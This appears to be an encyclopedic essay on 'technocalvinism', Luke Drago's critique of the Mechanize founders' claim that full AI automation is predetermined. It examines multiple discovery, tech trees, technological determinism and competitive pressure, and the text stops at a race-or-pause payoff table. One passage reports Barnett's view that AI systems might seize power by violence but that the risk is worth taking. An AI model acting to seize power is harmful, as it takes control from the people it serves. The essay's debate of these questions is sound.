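# Technocalvinism: the claim that AI development is predetermined by technical and economic forces

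## What does technocalvinism claim?

Technocalvinism is a critic's name for the view that physical constraints and economic incentives have already determined which technologies humanity will build, so nobody can steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI) or deserves blame for speeding it up. The word dates from October 2025, when Luke Drago used it in *Technocalvinism* to criticize an essay by the three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. The founders do not use the word, and part of Drago's definition does not describe their view well.

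People have argued about whether technology follows a course of its own since at least Karl Marx. Technocalvinism matters in practice because the people who say AI is inevitable are also recruiting engineers to build it.

### The essay by Mechanize's founders

In *The future of AI is already written*, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil (2025) argue that people in their field face a false choice between full automation and augmentation. Full automation means AI systems that replace human workers in whole jobs across the economy, while augmentation means AI systems that help a person do a task but still need that person. Barnett and his co-founders argue that somebody will build the replacements because they are far more useful than assistants, so the only decision left is whether to speed up their arrival or wait for others to build them.

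They defend this with four theses. The first is that "the tech tree is discovered, not forged". A tech tree is a branching diagram of technologies in which each depends on certain earlier ones. Nobody could invent the telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, or electric lighting before someone could generate electricity. This dependence is hard to dispute, but Barnett and colleagues also hold that people have little say over which technologies they develop, or when. As evidence, they cite multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same invention, and similarities between societies that had no contact with each other.

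The tech tree metaphor supports technocalvinism less than it seems to. The term comes from strategy games, where the tree limits what a player can research next but the player still chooses. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a project to map real history this way, putting all major innovations on one timeline with the connections between them. Such a diagram leaves out things people could have invented but never did, so it cannot show that no other branches were possible.

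The second thesis is that "we do not control our technological trajectory". The founders address apparent cases of restraint, in which people decided not to build, to delay or to limit a technology that they could build and had reason to want. For example, the United States nearly gave up nuclear power, and no country has pursued human cloning. The founders reply that giving up nuclear power cost little because coal, oil, gas and dams could do the same work for nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them. Cloning, the founders argue, would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one human generation. Their conclusion is narrower than the thesis. They claim that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", but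 allow that delaying it or regulating its use may be possible.

The next thesis is that full automation is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues argue that machines can in principle perform any task, so a country that declines to adopt AI will fall behind the rest, and a worker with better tools will remain a bottleneck that a fully autonomous system removes. The last thesis is that full automation is desirable. They expect material abundance, cures that lengthen billions of lives, an unprecedented burst of invention, and perhaps control over pain and mood. They think these gains will likely far outweigh the downsides, so they want full automation to come sooner.

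### The stream and the word "roughly"

Much of the argument relies on a metaphor. Barnett and colleagues write that humanity is more like "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" than the ship's captain people like to imagine. The stream follows the path of least resistance. Banning one technology or promoting another is like putting a barrier across the stream, which slows the water but doesn't stop it from reaching the valley floor.

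Taken literally, the image of a stream in a valley leaves more open than its tone suggests, because a stream can run early or late and by different channels. The image also has only one valley. On a watershed, a low ridge or a small, well-placed barrier can permanently determine which of two seas the rain reaches. Whether technological development has one possible outcome or several is a question of fact, and using the image means assuming there is only one.

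Barnett and colleagues claim only that the future course of civilization is fixed "to a first approximation", and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever it chooses now. In physics, "to a first approximation" means that the main term of a calculation is right and the corrections are small, but they never say how small. Their examples suggest how much variation they allow. They count writing as one technology that several civilizations reached separately, though Mesopotamians wrote on clay, Egyptians on papyrus, the Chinese on bamboo and Mesoamericans on bark paper. Setting aside such differences is reasonable for writing, but people who want to steer AI often care about exactly the differences that "roughly" might cover, such as a ten-year delay or whether safeguards arrive before the systems that need them.

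Critics noticed that the essay's claim shifts in strength. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* opened a discussion in which one commenter called the essay a motte and bailey throughout, meaning that it makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one under attack, and returns to the bold one afterwards. Drago makes a more specific complaint. The founders first write that technologies in general appear almost by themselves once the conditions are in place, but after discussing nuclear power they limit the claim to technologies that offer a decisive advantage. He thinks this makes the claim unfalsifiable, because anyone can say that a technology people did without must not have been decisive.

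The charge is partly right. A defender could answer it by saying in advance which technologies are decisive, and Barnett and colleagues do say so about AI. But they don't give a date by which AI's absence would count against their claim. This matters because, judging by their treatment of cloning, forty years without a technology would apparently prove little. Another commenter in Kulveit's thread argued from the cloning case that if humanity can delay a technology for a generation, delaying superhuman AI that long might be very useful, even to someone who accepts that it will eventually come.

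### Calvin, and the matter of blame

On Drago's definition, technocalvinism holds that the course of technology is "preordained beyond human control" and that the people who push it forward are therefore "blameless". The name alludes to John Calvin, the sixteenth-century French Protestant reformer, and to his doctrine of double predestination. On that doctrine God has decided, before any person draws breath, whom he will save and whom he will damn. It is "double" because the decree covers the damned as well as the saved. In Drago's analogy, physics and the market take the place of the decree. (Calvin held the damned guilty all the same, so the theology supports only the first half of the definition.)

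The second half is Drago's own reading of Mechanize. The founders never write in the essay that people who speed up AI are free of blame. They argue that speeding it up is good, as one would expect from people who want credit for it. Barnett made the same argument in his own name when he replied to Kulveit, writing that faster AI development will bring medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives and will raise the quality of life everywhere. He thinks AI systems might seize power by violence, but that this is unlikely enough for the lives saved to justify the risk. Some may think he weighs the two badly, and Kulveit suspects that clever people are rationalising, but by weighing them Barnett accepts that the decision needs a defence.

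Inevitability still matters to the founders' case because it rules out "never", even for readers who would have chosen it. The benefits of full automation then only have to outweigh whatever people would gain by waiting, rather than the loss of a world without it. The founders' opening remark, that others will do the job in any case, also makes abstaining look pointless. Drago's reading therefore has some basis, although it attributes to the founders a conclusion they did not draw.

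Others do draw that conclusion. Miessler, in *There Is Only One Technology*, describes humans as apes moving through a tech tree, unable to stop unless something stops them, and likes this picture because it "takes the guilt and blame out of the conversation". Critics objected to this use of determinism well before the Mechanize essay. Sally Wyatt, in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), complained that determinism leaves no room for human choice and "absolves us from responsibility for the technologies we make and use". STS Infrastructures' *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?* (2019) highlights this line from her chapter.

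### Five claims in one

The view runs together several claims that need separate evidence:

1. Humanity will eventually build AI of a given kind. For Mechanize, that means AI able to replace people in virtually every job.
2. Technologies will arrive in a fixed order.
3. They will take a fixed form.
4. Nobody can change this.
5. So nobody is to blame for hastening it.

None of the claims in the list follows from the one above it, but each sounds like a restatement of the last, so it is easy to accept one and then accept the next without further argument.

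Even if people will eventually build every feasible tool for breaking into computers and every feasible tool for protecting them, the order in which they build them remains open. Drago compares this to older weapons, where nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. This leaves room for differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. Someone can accept that a dangerous technology will arrive and still work to ensure that the protection arrives first.

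Even if technologies have to be invented in a fixed order, the form they take can vary. Engineers needed a working steam engine before they could build a steam railway, but they could choose the gauge, the distance between the rails. Russia and most of Western Europe settled on different gauges and still have them. Economists call a process path-dependent when early and sometimes accidental events decide which of several possible outcomes it reaches. Once a country has laid thousands of kilometres of track and bought trains to match, changing the gauge costs more than it is worth, which is called lock-in. The choice between augmentation and full automation might depend on early events in the same way, or one might be so much better that the early history makes no difference. We can't tell which from the tech tree alone.

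Even an outcome that is certain in every detail may be within somebody's power to change. Carmakers are physically able to leave the brakes off next year's cars, but they will fit them because they and their customers want brakes and the law requires them. Philosophers distinguish determinism, which holds that an outcome follows from causes that may include people's decisions, from fatalism, which holds that the outcome will occur whatever anyone does. When Barnett and colleagues write that the same technologies will come "regardless of what choices we make now", their wording is fatalist, at least about which technologies eventually arrive, but their arguments are determinist. Competition and profit produce technologies through the decisions of firms and governments, so evidence about competition shows, at most, that firms and governments will decide in a certain way.

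Getting from there to "nobody can change this" requires showing that no person or group could alter the incentives. Kulveit sees a major hole in the argument here. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated today, but says that could change, and that a civilization able to act on its intentions could navigate the tech tree. One reply in the thread objected that such a change is uncertain and might take a hundred or five hundred years, while the problem will arrive in ten to fifty. Both sides have a point, and together they show that "nobody" is too vague. The claim needs to specify whether it means no single engineer, no company, no state, or no alliance of states, and over what period.

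Finally, people can be responsible for when an inevitable event happens. Everyone will die, but a poisoner who brings a death forward by twenty years has still committed murder. Mechanize says it can affect the timing of full automation. How automation arrives matters too. A commenter on Kulveit's post observed that a car travelling at sixty miles an hour can stop by braking or by hitting a wall, and that the people inside will care which. Mechanize's conduct therefore has to be judged by its effects, even if full automation is inevitable. This doesn't show that Mechanize is doing wrong, since hastening automation deserves praise if it is as good as the founders believe.

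### The mild version

One can hold the first claim without the rest, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom showed well before the Mechanize essay. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, calls this claim the Technological Completion Conjecture, which is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

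The conjecture predicts completion only if research doesn't stop for good first, as it might after a catastrophe. It is about capabilities, such as crossing an ocean in a day, which several different machines might provide. This is why Bostrom expects completion. If people neglect the direct route to a capability, they may still reach it by an indirect one, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort. On this view, funding decisions change when a capability arrives but not whether it does.

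Bostrom says the conjecture is not a tautology and describes two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop some capability that they could, even though research in general continues. The second possibility is more relevant here because it includes lasting restraint. Bostrom does not rule it out, and he suggests that someone who finds the general idea plausible might look for exceptions.

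He also leaves much open. He writes that in a re-run of history, the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time and place, or been replaced by a slow trickle of invention. History may even have had forks that could have led to quite different technological systems. A capability may go unused. The consequences of completion may depend on the order in which technologies come, the laws and customs around them, the choices of individuals and institutions, and chance.

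An example from the same essay shows why such a view is coherent. It may be very hard to say where a traveller will be an hour after setting out, but easy to say that she will have reached her destination after five, so long-range predictions can be safer than short-range ones. Barnett and colleagues use the same idea in their image of a valley floor. But they also claim that development would happen in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way. That amounts to predicting much of the traveller's route, which a forecast of her destination does not support.

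### Technological determinism

Both positions are close to technological determinism, an older family of theories on which technology develops by its own logic, or shapes society more than society shapes it, or both. The term probably comes from Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929), an American economist and sociologist who thought that working with machines changes how people think. Its most famous slogan comes from Marx, who wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. MacKenzie, in *Marx and the Machine*, considers that sentence an almost unrivalled summary of technological determinism but a misleading guide to Marx, whose long treatment of machinery in *Capital* points in a quite different direction. Like "technocalvinism", "technological determinism" is mostly a term people apply to their opponents. Historians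 who have closely studied the origins of particular technologies generally regard them as social products, open to political control.

Drago says that technocalvinism claims much more than technological determinism does, because it treats technology as the only relevant factor in progress rather than just a central one. That is unfair to the Mechanize essay, which gives economic incentives at least as much weight as engineering. Drago's comparison also uses one of the weaker forms of determinism, while the stronger forms already include the idea that technology develops outside human control.

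Political scientist Bruce Bimber's 1990 distinction between three senses of "technological determinism" is more useful for placing the essay. In the normative sense, technology governs a society because the society has come to judge everything by efficiency and productivity and has set aside its ethical and political standards. In the nomological sense (from the Greek word for law), the laws of nature and the existing state of technology determine what comes next, and social arrangements follow, whatever anyone's values are. The third sense is that technology has unintended consequences, which nobody foresaw and nobody can control. Bimber thought only the nomological sense deserved the name, because the normative sense traces everything back to human values and the third is only the claim that the future is hard to foresee.

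Mechanize's founders intend the outcome they predict, so the unintended-consequences account of determinism has little to do with them. Their essay is nomological in its wording. It describes a technology tree that nobody designed and a course that physical constraints help to fix, and it claims that certain social structures, as well as technologies, must emerge at given stages of development. But the essay also relies on "unavoidable economic incentives". Unlike physical constraints, incentives depend on prices, laws, rivalries and what people want, and governments alter some of them every year with taxes and subsidies. If the incentives behind full automation really are beyond anyone's control, Barnett and colleagues have a nomological argument. If people can change them, even with great difficulty, the essay describes determinism in Bimber's normative sense, in which a society follows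 efficiency because it has put efficiency first and could decide to change that priority.

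## Do simultaneous inventions show that technology follows a fixed order?

The founders of Mechanize argue for a fixed order mainly from cases of independent invention. People who knew nothing of each other's work have often invented the same thing within months of each other, and civilizations without contact have developed similar tools. Sociologists have collected such cases for a century. These cases are good evidence that someone else would have made most famous inventions if their inventors had not. They are much weaker evidence that inventions must come in a particular order, and they are evidence against the idea that inventions must take a particular form.

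### The case for a fixed order

Barnett and colleagues cite three simultaneous inventions as evidence that once the prerequisites exist, "invention follows quickly". In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to smelt aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly first ran their jet engines a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on a telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an invention in progress, for an almost identical design. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

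The classic collection of simultaneous inventions is William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). The two sociologists searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks from 1420 to 1901 and listed 148 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. For example, at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once the railway and the electric motor existed. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, though nobody can know it in advance.

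In "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961), the sociologist of science Robert Merton called a discovery that several people make independently a multiple, and one that only a single person makes a singleton. He had 264 multiples but thought the true number was far higher, because scientists who learn that somebody has beaten them usually drop the work and leave no record of it. In his view, nearly every singleton would have been a multiple if the first announcement hadn't led others to stop, so singletons are the cases that need a special explanation.

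In "Do Machines Make History?" (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner gave three reasons to believe that technologies come in a fixed order. Different inventors often arrive at the same thing at about the same time. Technology advances step by step, without leaps far beyond what people already know. And experts can predict the next steps with some success, which would be impossible if development had no direction. Heilbroner thought the order depended on existing knowledge and on the skills and industries a society needs to turn that knowledge into working machines. His third reason is hard to reconcile with the view of Ogburn and Thomas, who thought inventions were inevitable but unforeseeable.

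The most direct evidence about order comes from *Convergence*, a chapter of technology writer Kevin Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* (2010). Kelly used archaeologist John Troeng's catalogue of 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia and Australia. People in the Americas also made 22 of them. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which each region acquired the innovations. On a scale where 1 means identical sequences, the score was 0.93 for three regions and 0.85 for all four.

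Barnett and colleagues also cite the meeting of the Spaniards and the Aztecs in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separation. Both societies had irrigation and terraced fields, street grids around public plazas, money, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and standing armies. They infer that there is often "only one efficient method" of solving a problem, and they see the same pattern in biology, where vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) evolved camera-like eyes separately.

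### What the counts measure

A list of multiples can't include the discoveries that nobody made. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, and Dean Simonton, a psychologist, estimated what was missing with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens when it has many independent chances to happen. Suppose many researchers each have a small chance of making a given discovery, and on average *m* of them succeed. Then the probability that exactly *k* of them succeed is

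P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Researchers can estimate *m* from multiples alone, because under the formula discoveries by three people are *m*/3 times as common as discoveries by two. Price used an average of 1, and Simonton found averages close to 1 when he fitted the formula to several lists. An average of 3 would mean a much more crowded field.

| | Average of 1 | Average of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes the discovery | 37% | 5% |
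| One person makes it | 37% | 15% |
| Two or more people make it | 26% | 80% |
| Multiples, as a share of discoveries made | 42% | 84% |
| Chance that a given discoverer had no rival | 37% | 5% |

The last row can be worked out from 1,000 possible discoveries. With an average of 1 discoverer each, researchers miss 368, one person makes each of another 368, and two or more people make each of the remaining 264. That comes to 1,000 discoverers, of whom 368 were alone. If one of those 368 had died young, nobody else would have made that discovery in the same period. With an average of 3, there are 3,000 discoverers, and only about 150 of them, or 5%, were alone.

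So the model gives a measure of how replaceable individuals are. It has no bearing on order, because the formula contains no dates. If researchers had made the same 1,000 discoveries in reverse, every figure in the table would be the same. It has no bearing on form either, since whoever draws up the list decides what counts as one discovery. And at the average that Price used, researchers miss more than a third of what they could have found, which is an odd result to cite for inevitability. (A later generation may find some of it.)

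Kelly took the Poisson pattern as a sign that who discovers what is essentially random. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found that the pattern doesn't hold. They studied 12,564 influential papers that had each displaced an older one, meaning that later authors cited the new paper without the old. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as one multiple discovery. A few discoveries had far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. The same long tail appeared in Merton's list, in Simonton's 1,434 cases and in 880 cases from a database of protein structures. Li and colleagues still think Merton was right that breakthroughs come in multiples. But some of their multiples are doubtful. For example, they count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as independent discoverers of the double helix alongside James Watson and Francis Crick, who had used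 Franklin's X-ray data.

A long tail matters because it can raise the share of discoveries that researchers miss without changing the average number of discoverers. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have an average of 5.8 discoverers each and the other half an average of 0.2. The overall average is still 3, but researchers miss 41% of the discoveries, compared with 5% if every discovery had an average of 3. Nearly all the missed discoveries are in the half with an average of 0.2.

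Modern surveys suggest that most research is not duplicated. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that lists of famous multiples show only that independent discovery can happen, and he gathers studies that tried to measure how often it does. In Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey of American scientists, 63% said they had been scooped at least once, but only 1.2% had already been scooped on their current project. If they were on average halfway through, that implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had data on almost every protein structure that biologists had worked out, and found that independent teams had worked on the same structure in 2.9% of cases. The US patent office ruled on competing claims to the same invention for about 0.02% of patents, although this figure excludes inventors who search the records and give up.

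If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2 to 3% a year, then after twenty years it is still more likely than not that nobody else has. If the chance is 10% a year, that probability falls to 12%. Clancy thinks the higher figure may be more accurate for obviously important work. In Hill and Stein's data, proteins that several teams solved drew 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. He concludes that the central ideas in human knowledge are robust but the peripheral ones are not, and that the most fragile ideas are those whose importance nobody recognizes beforehand.

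This partly supports Barnett and colleagues. The rewards of automating work are highly visible, so if one group didn't develop the technology, many others probably would. But this only bears on whether work gets automated, and they also claim to know the order and manner in which it will happen.

### The same invention, made independently

An invention has more inventors when it is described more loosely. Historians count 23 people who made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison, with different filaments, wires and voltages. The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that tens of thousands of people may think of the same possibility, but that only about one in ten gets through each later stage, from seeing how it might work to making a device that runs reliably, and that usually only one gets the world to adopt it. Kelly therefore accepts that the electric light bulb was inevitable but a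 coil of tungsten in an oval glass bulb was not.

Some discoveries that look like one thing are really several. Historians used to credit several scientists with discovering the conservation of energy at about the same time. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014), looked closely and saw instead the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the pieces from which others soon assembled the theory.

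That objection doesn't apply to every case. Hall and Héroult used the same process. Whitty describes an even more exact match. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions, appeared in a book by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and in one by Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Historians who looked for contact between the two found none.

Even when separate teams make the same discovery, their versions can differ in ways that matter. Nuclear research during the Second World War is a good test because secrecy kept the teams apart. The physicist Spencer Weart found that six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, had each derived the four-factor formula, which is used to calculate whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. Kelly says the formula was indisputably inevitable. But the teams wrote it differently and gave it different weight. Four mostly ignored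 it as theory, while the other two used it in experiments, and one of those two went on to build the bomb.

Another difficulty is that "independent" usually means only that the inventors didn't copy each other. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) describes such discoveries as products of a community whose members constantly exchange ideas. People who read the same books and work on the same problems tend to find the same answers, but that doesn't mean they had to work on those problems.

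Merton included this condition in his own account. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when knowledge and tools accumulate and when social needs or developments within science lead enough investigators to turn their attention to a problem. Governments, firms and charities redirect that attention whenever they decide what to fund, but defenders of a fixed order tend to quote the part about knowledge and tools.

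When communities stop exchanging ideas, their work diverges. Clancy reports a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger of the First World War, when enemy journals arrived more than a year late and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of papers from the two camps grew less alike each year until the war ended. After the Cold War, American mathematicians found whole areas that their Soviet colleagues had developed without them. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had asked Americans about one problem for twenty years before a Soviet mathematician could help him. How much this divergence harmed research is less clear, and the most important results may have crossed the border anyway.

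Individuals can also change a field's direction even when the field would continue without them. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), followed areas of the life sciences after an eminent researcher died early. The researcher's collaborators published less in the area, and outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and a disproportionate share of their papers became highly cited.

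### Civilizations without contact

Comparing separated societies avoids the problem of shared reading, and the parallels are impressive. Kelly cites the archaeologist John Rowe's list of 60 cultural innovations common to the ancient Mediterranean and the high Andes, including slingshots, reed boats and counting boards. Hunters in both South America and Southeast Asia invented the blowgun, poisoned darts, a quiver to carry the darts safely and the same odd way of aiming. Some parallels may have a common outside cause. Researchers cited in Vice's *what it means that humans invented farming twice* think farming became more or less inevitable once the Ice Age had ended and the climate suited it.

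Kelly's correlations of 0.93 and 0.85 are good evidence for a broad progression from stone flakes to metalwork, but they are compatible with a lot of freedom in the order along the way. Troeng's catalogue contains only innovations that arose in at least three regions, so it leaves out anything invented in only one or two. It also covers such a long period that simple tools would come before complicated ones almost anywhere. Suppose two regions shared only a division of their inventions into three equal eras, and the order within each era was completely random. The usual rank correlation between them would still average about 0.89.

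The Aztec comparison has the same fault, because Barnett and colleagues list what the two societies shared but not what only the Spaniards had, such as steel, guns and ocean-going ships. The number zero, which is on their list, reached Spain from India through the Arab world, and the Romans had run an empire without it.

Drago's example is the wheel, which the founders count among the technologies that separate civilizations developed. Mesoamericans knew about wheels but put them only on toys. The Maya built raised roads, one more than sixty miles long, but used no carts on them. The common explanation is that Mesoamerica had no animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts, and that the Incas in South America had llamas but used them to carry packs rather than pull carts.

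A defender could say that carts weren't worth building where porters were plentiful and the ground was steep. That may well be true, and it fits the idea that people adopt technologies that are worth the effort. But which technologies are worth the effort would then depend on a region's animals, terrain and labour, so this explanation doesn't support a universal order. Societies also varied in whether they developed states and writing. Drago notes that people in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed states, and Maas, in *No True Scotland*, mentions Cahokia, a complex hierarchical society in North America that had no writing.

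Movable type raises another problem for the idea of a fixed order, because how much it mattered in China and Europe depended on scripts chosen long before. Bi Sheng made type from baked clay in China in the 1040s, four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg printed with metal type in Germany. Most Chinese printers went on carving whole pages into wooden blocks, since their script needed thousands of characters. In Europe, where an alphabet needs only a few dozen letters, type spread across the continent within decades.

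The eye is also a poor example of a single efficient method. Insects thrive with compound eyes, which are made of many small units. Even the camera eyes of vertebrates and octopuses differ, since a vertebrate's nerve fibres cross the front of the retina and leave a blind spot, while an octopus's run behind the retina.

### Late inventions and loose sequences

If invention follows quickly once it becomes possible, long delays should be rare. Asterisk's account of the historical tech tree describes one such delay, the invention of the hourglass. People in the Middle East learned to blow glass about 2,000 years ago, and the Egyptians had used water clocks long before that, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Europeans had already built mechanical clocks by then, even though the hourglass is simpler and nothing about glass or sand required it to come later.

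The scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, a microwave-amplifying forerunner of the laser, also existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to the historian Joan Bromberg. Brian Potter, a writer on technology whom (Roughly) Daily quotes, suspects that such delays are common. Drago adds that the Greeks built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

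Kelly responds to cases like these by arguing that an invention too far ahead of its time is useless. Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity in 1865, and biologists ignored them for 35 years because the laws didn't answer the questions of the day. When the questions changed, three scientists rediscovered them within a few years of each other. His argument explains some delays, but again makes timing depend on what people want to know. It is also hard to see why people would have had no use for an hourglass for thirteen centuries.

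Some technologies depend on earlier ones, but these dependencies leave much of the order of invention open. The historical tech tree holds more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 links, and its maker describes it as a directed acyclic graph, a set of arrows from earlier technologies to later ones that never loop back. It fixes the order of two technologies only if a path of arrows joins them. For example, two chains of ten inventions each might have no links between them. Inventors must complete each chain in order, but they can interleave the two in 184,756 ways, including finishing either chain before starting the other. If one chain leads to a weapon and the other to a defence against it, the dependencies allow either to come first.

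In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy reaches a similar view. Existing technologies can be combined in an enormous number of ways, inventors explore these haphazardly, and whatever gets an early lead tends to keep it. But perhaps only a few combinations are useful, and many routes may lead to the discovery of the same laws of nature. He suspects that the major kinds of technology would eventually appear in any rerun of history, but that policy can do a lot to change their timing, order and details. Barnett and colleagues could accept this and still conclude that full automation will come one day, but they would have to give up the claim that technologies develop "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way".

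### What would count against the thesis

Drago's complaint that the thesis is unfalsifiable applies to its timescale as well as to the meaning of "decisive". Wheels are now common in Mexico City, states cover the globe, and engineers have worked out how the Romans made their concrete. A defender can therefore answer any example of divergence by saying that the critic hasn't waited long enough. Drago objects that this confuses diffusion with invention. Once one society has a technology, others can copy it, so its presence everywhere isn't evidence that each would have invented it. And if the Romans had never made their concrete, we wouldn't know that it was missing.

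Maas notes that defenders of the thesis can also dismiss counterexamples because they come from premodern societies. In a later essay, Heilbroner gave a respectable reason for doing something similar. He argued that technical change looks more contingent before capitalism because no economic "force field" guided it. But anyone who dismisses premodern counterexamples must also give up premodern parallels, such as the Aztecs' street grids and Kelly's 53 prehistoric innovations.

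Drago is right about these defences, but the claims are testable once somebody states them precisely. For discoveries, Clancy proposes checking how many of the hundred most cited Soviet mathematics papers that never reached the West had a Western counterpart. A high proportion would support Merton, and a low one would count against him even for important work. To test whether technology follows a fixed order, historians could list every major invention of one isolated society, including those unique to it, and compare the list with another society's. It would count against the thesis if societies with the same prerequisites often acquired important technologies in opposite orders. To make "invention follows quickly" testable, somebody only has to specify a number of years. The hourglass already rules out any number below about 1,300, unless the founders add that demand must also be strong.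 That addition would be reasonable, but it would make the argument depend on the strength of the incentives rather than on the shape of the tech tree.

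## Does competition leave firms and states a choice?

Barnett and colleagues appeal to competition to support the claims they can't prove from the tech tree. They argue that firms that don't adopt a new technology have higher costs or worse products, so they lose customers to those that do. States that don't adopt it fall behind in wealth and weapons, and stronger neighbours can then coerce or conquer them. The holdouts either adopt the technology or disappear, so it spreads regardless of what anyone prefers.

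The historian Alex Roland compares a new technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the comparison still holds for AI. Someone who believes in selection by competition would answer that firms and states can't safely refuse a technology once their rivals have adopted it.

### Dafoe's theory

The political scientist Allan Dafoe worked out this argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), under the name military–economic adaptationism. In his theory, people keep trying new sociotechnical systems, meaning technologies together with the organisations, laws and habits that surround them. Economic and military competition favours the systems that make a society richer or stronger, and so confines development to certain paths.

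Dafoe treats this as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which something always selects among the variants, but it need not be war or trade. It could be buyers' tastes or the interests of whoever holds power, which is roughly what the milder critics of determinism believe. Determinism then holds to the degree that military and economic pressure outweighs everything else.

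How much choice competition leaves also depends on scale. Dafoe argues that determinists and their critics can both be right, because they look at different stretches of history. Over ten years, a single firm can survive a bad decision, and a government can reject a useful machine for its own reasons. Over centuries and across many societies, such refusals matter less, because rivals have had time to exploit them and one society's refusal doesn't bind the others.

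There is some evidence that competition pushes states to adopt technology. States get most of their technology from abroad, and how intensively they use it accounts for much of the difference in their economic development. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. But the amount of competition depends on how the international system is arranged, which changes over time.

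Dafoe's theory could support the Mechanize founders' claim that somebody will eventually automate most work. It gives much less support to their claim that nobody can affect how this happens, because a few companies and governments will make those decisions over years or decades. Anyone applying the theory at that scale has to argue that AI gives such a large advantage that competition does in a few years what used to take centuries.

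### Where selection is weak

Selection works best on large populations. Thousands of restaurants open every year, and the ones that lose money close, so the survivors are mostly restaurants that cover their costs. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and people who write about an international race usually have two states in mind. In a group that small, luck or a government subsidy can keep a weak competitor alive. Competitors can also watch each other and negotiate, which thousands of restaurants cannot do.

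Selection also depends on results arriving quickly. *Engines of power* (2023), which Dafoe himself wrote with Jeffrey Ding, argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity affect military power broadly but only after a long delay. If AI is similar, a state that adopts it slowly may not be at a military disadvantage for decades. In the meantime, its government can't judge policies by seeing which states lose, so it has to guess which one will work.

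A firm or state that accepts a limit can fall behind rivals that don't, but this pressure weakens when they all accept the same limit. A sprinter who refuses to take drugs may lose to those who take them, but if testers enforce a ban on everyone, the race is as competitive as before.

Even under strong competition, some who don't adapt survive. *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist's reply to the Mechanize essay, includes the Amish and the king of Thailand among its examples. It notes that water can stay frozen on a mountain for a very long time, even if it will eventually run downhill. The Amish are a doubtful example, though, because their ability to do without modern technology depends partly on living in a country whose army uses it.

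A determinist can reply that the argument works even if nobody is conquered, because leaders see the danger coming and adopt the technology before that happens, as Milner and Solstad describe. This answers the objection about numbers well, since two frightened rivals are enough. But how people act on fear depends on how they judge the situation. They may misjudge it, or they may fear the technology more than they fear each other. Finding out which fear is stronger requires looking at the choices rivals face.

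### Two players

Suppose that two rivals, A and B, can each pause or race. The table gives A's payoff first and then B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

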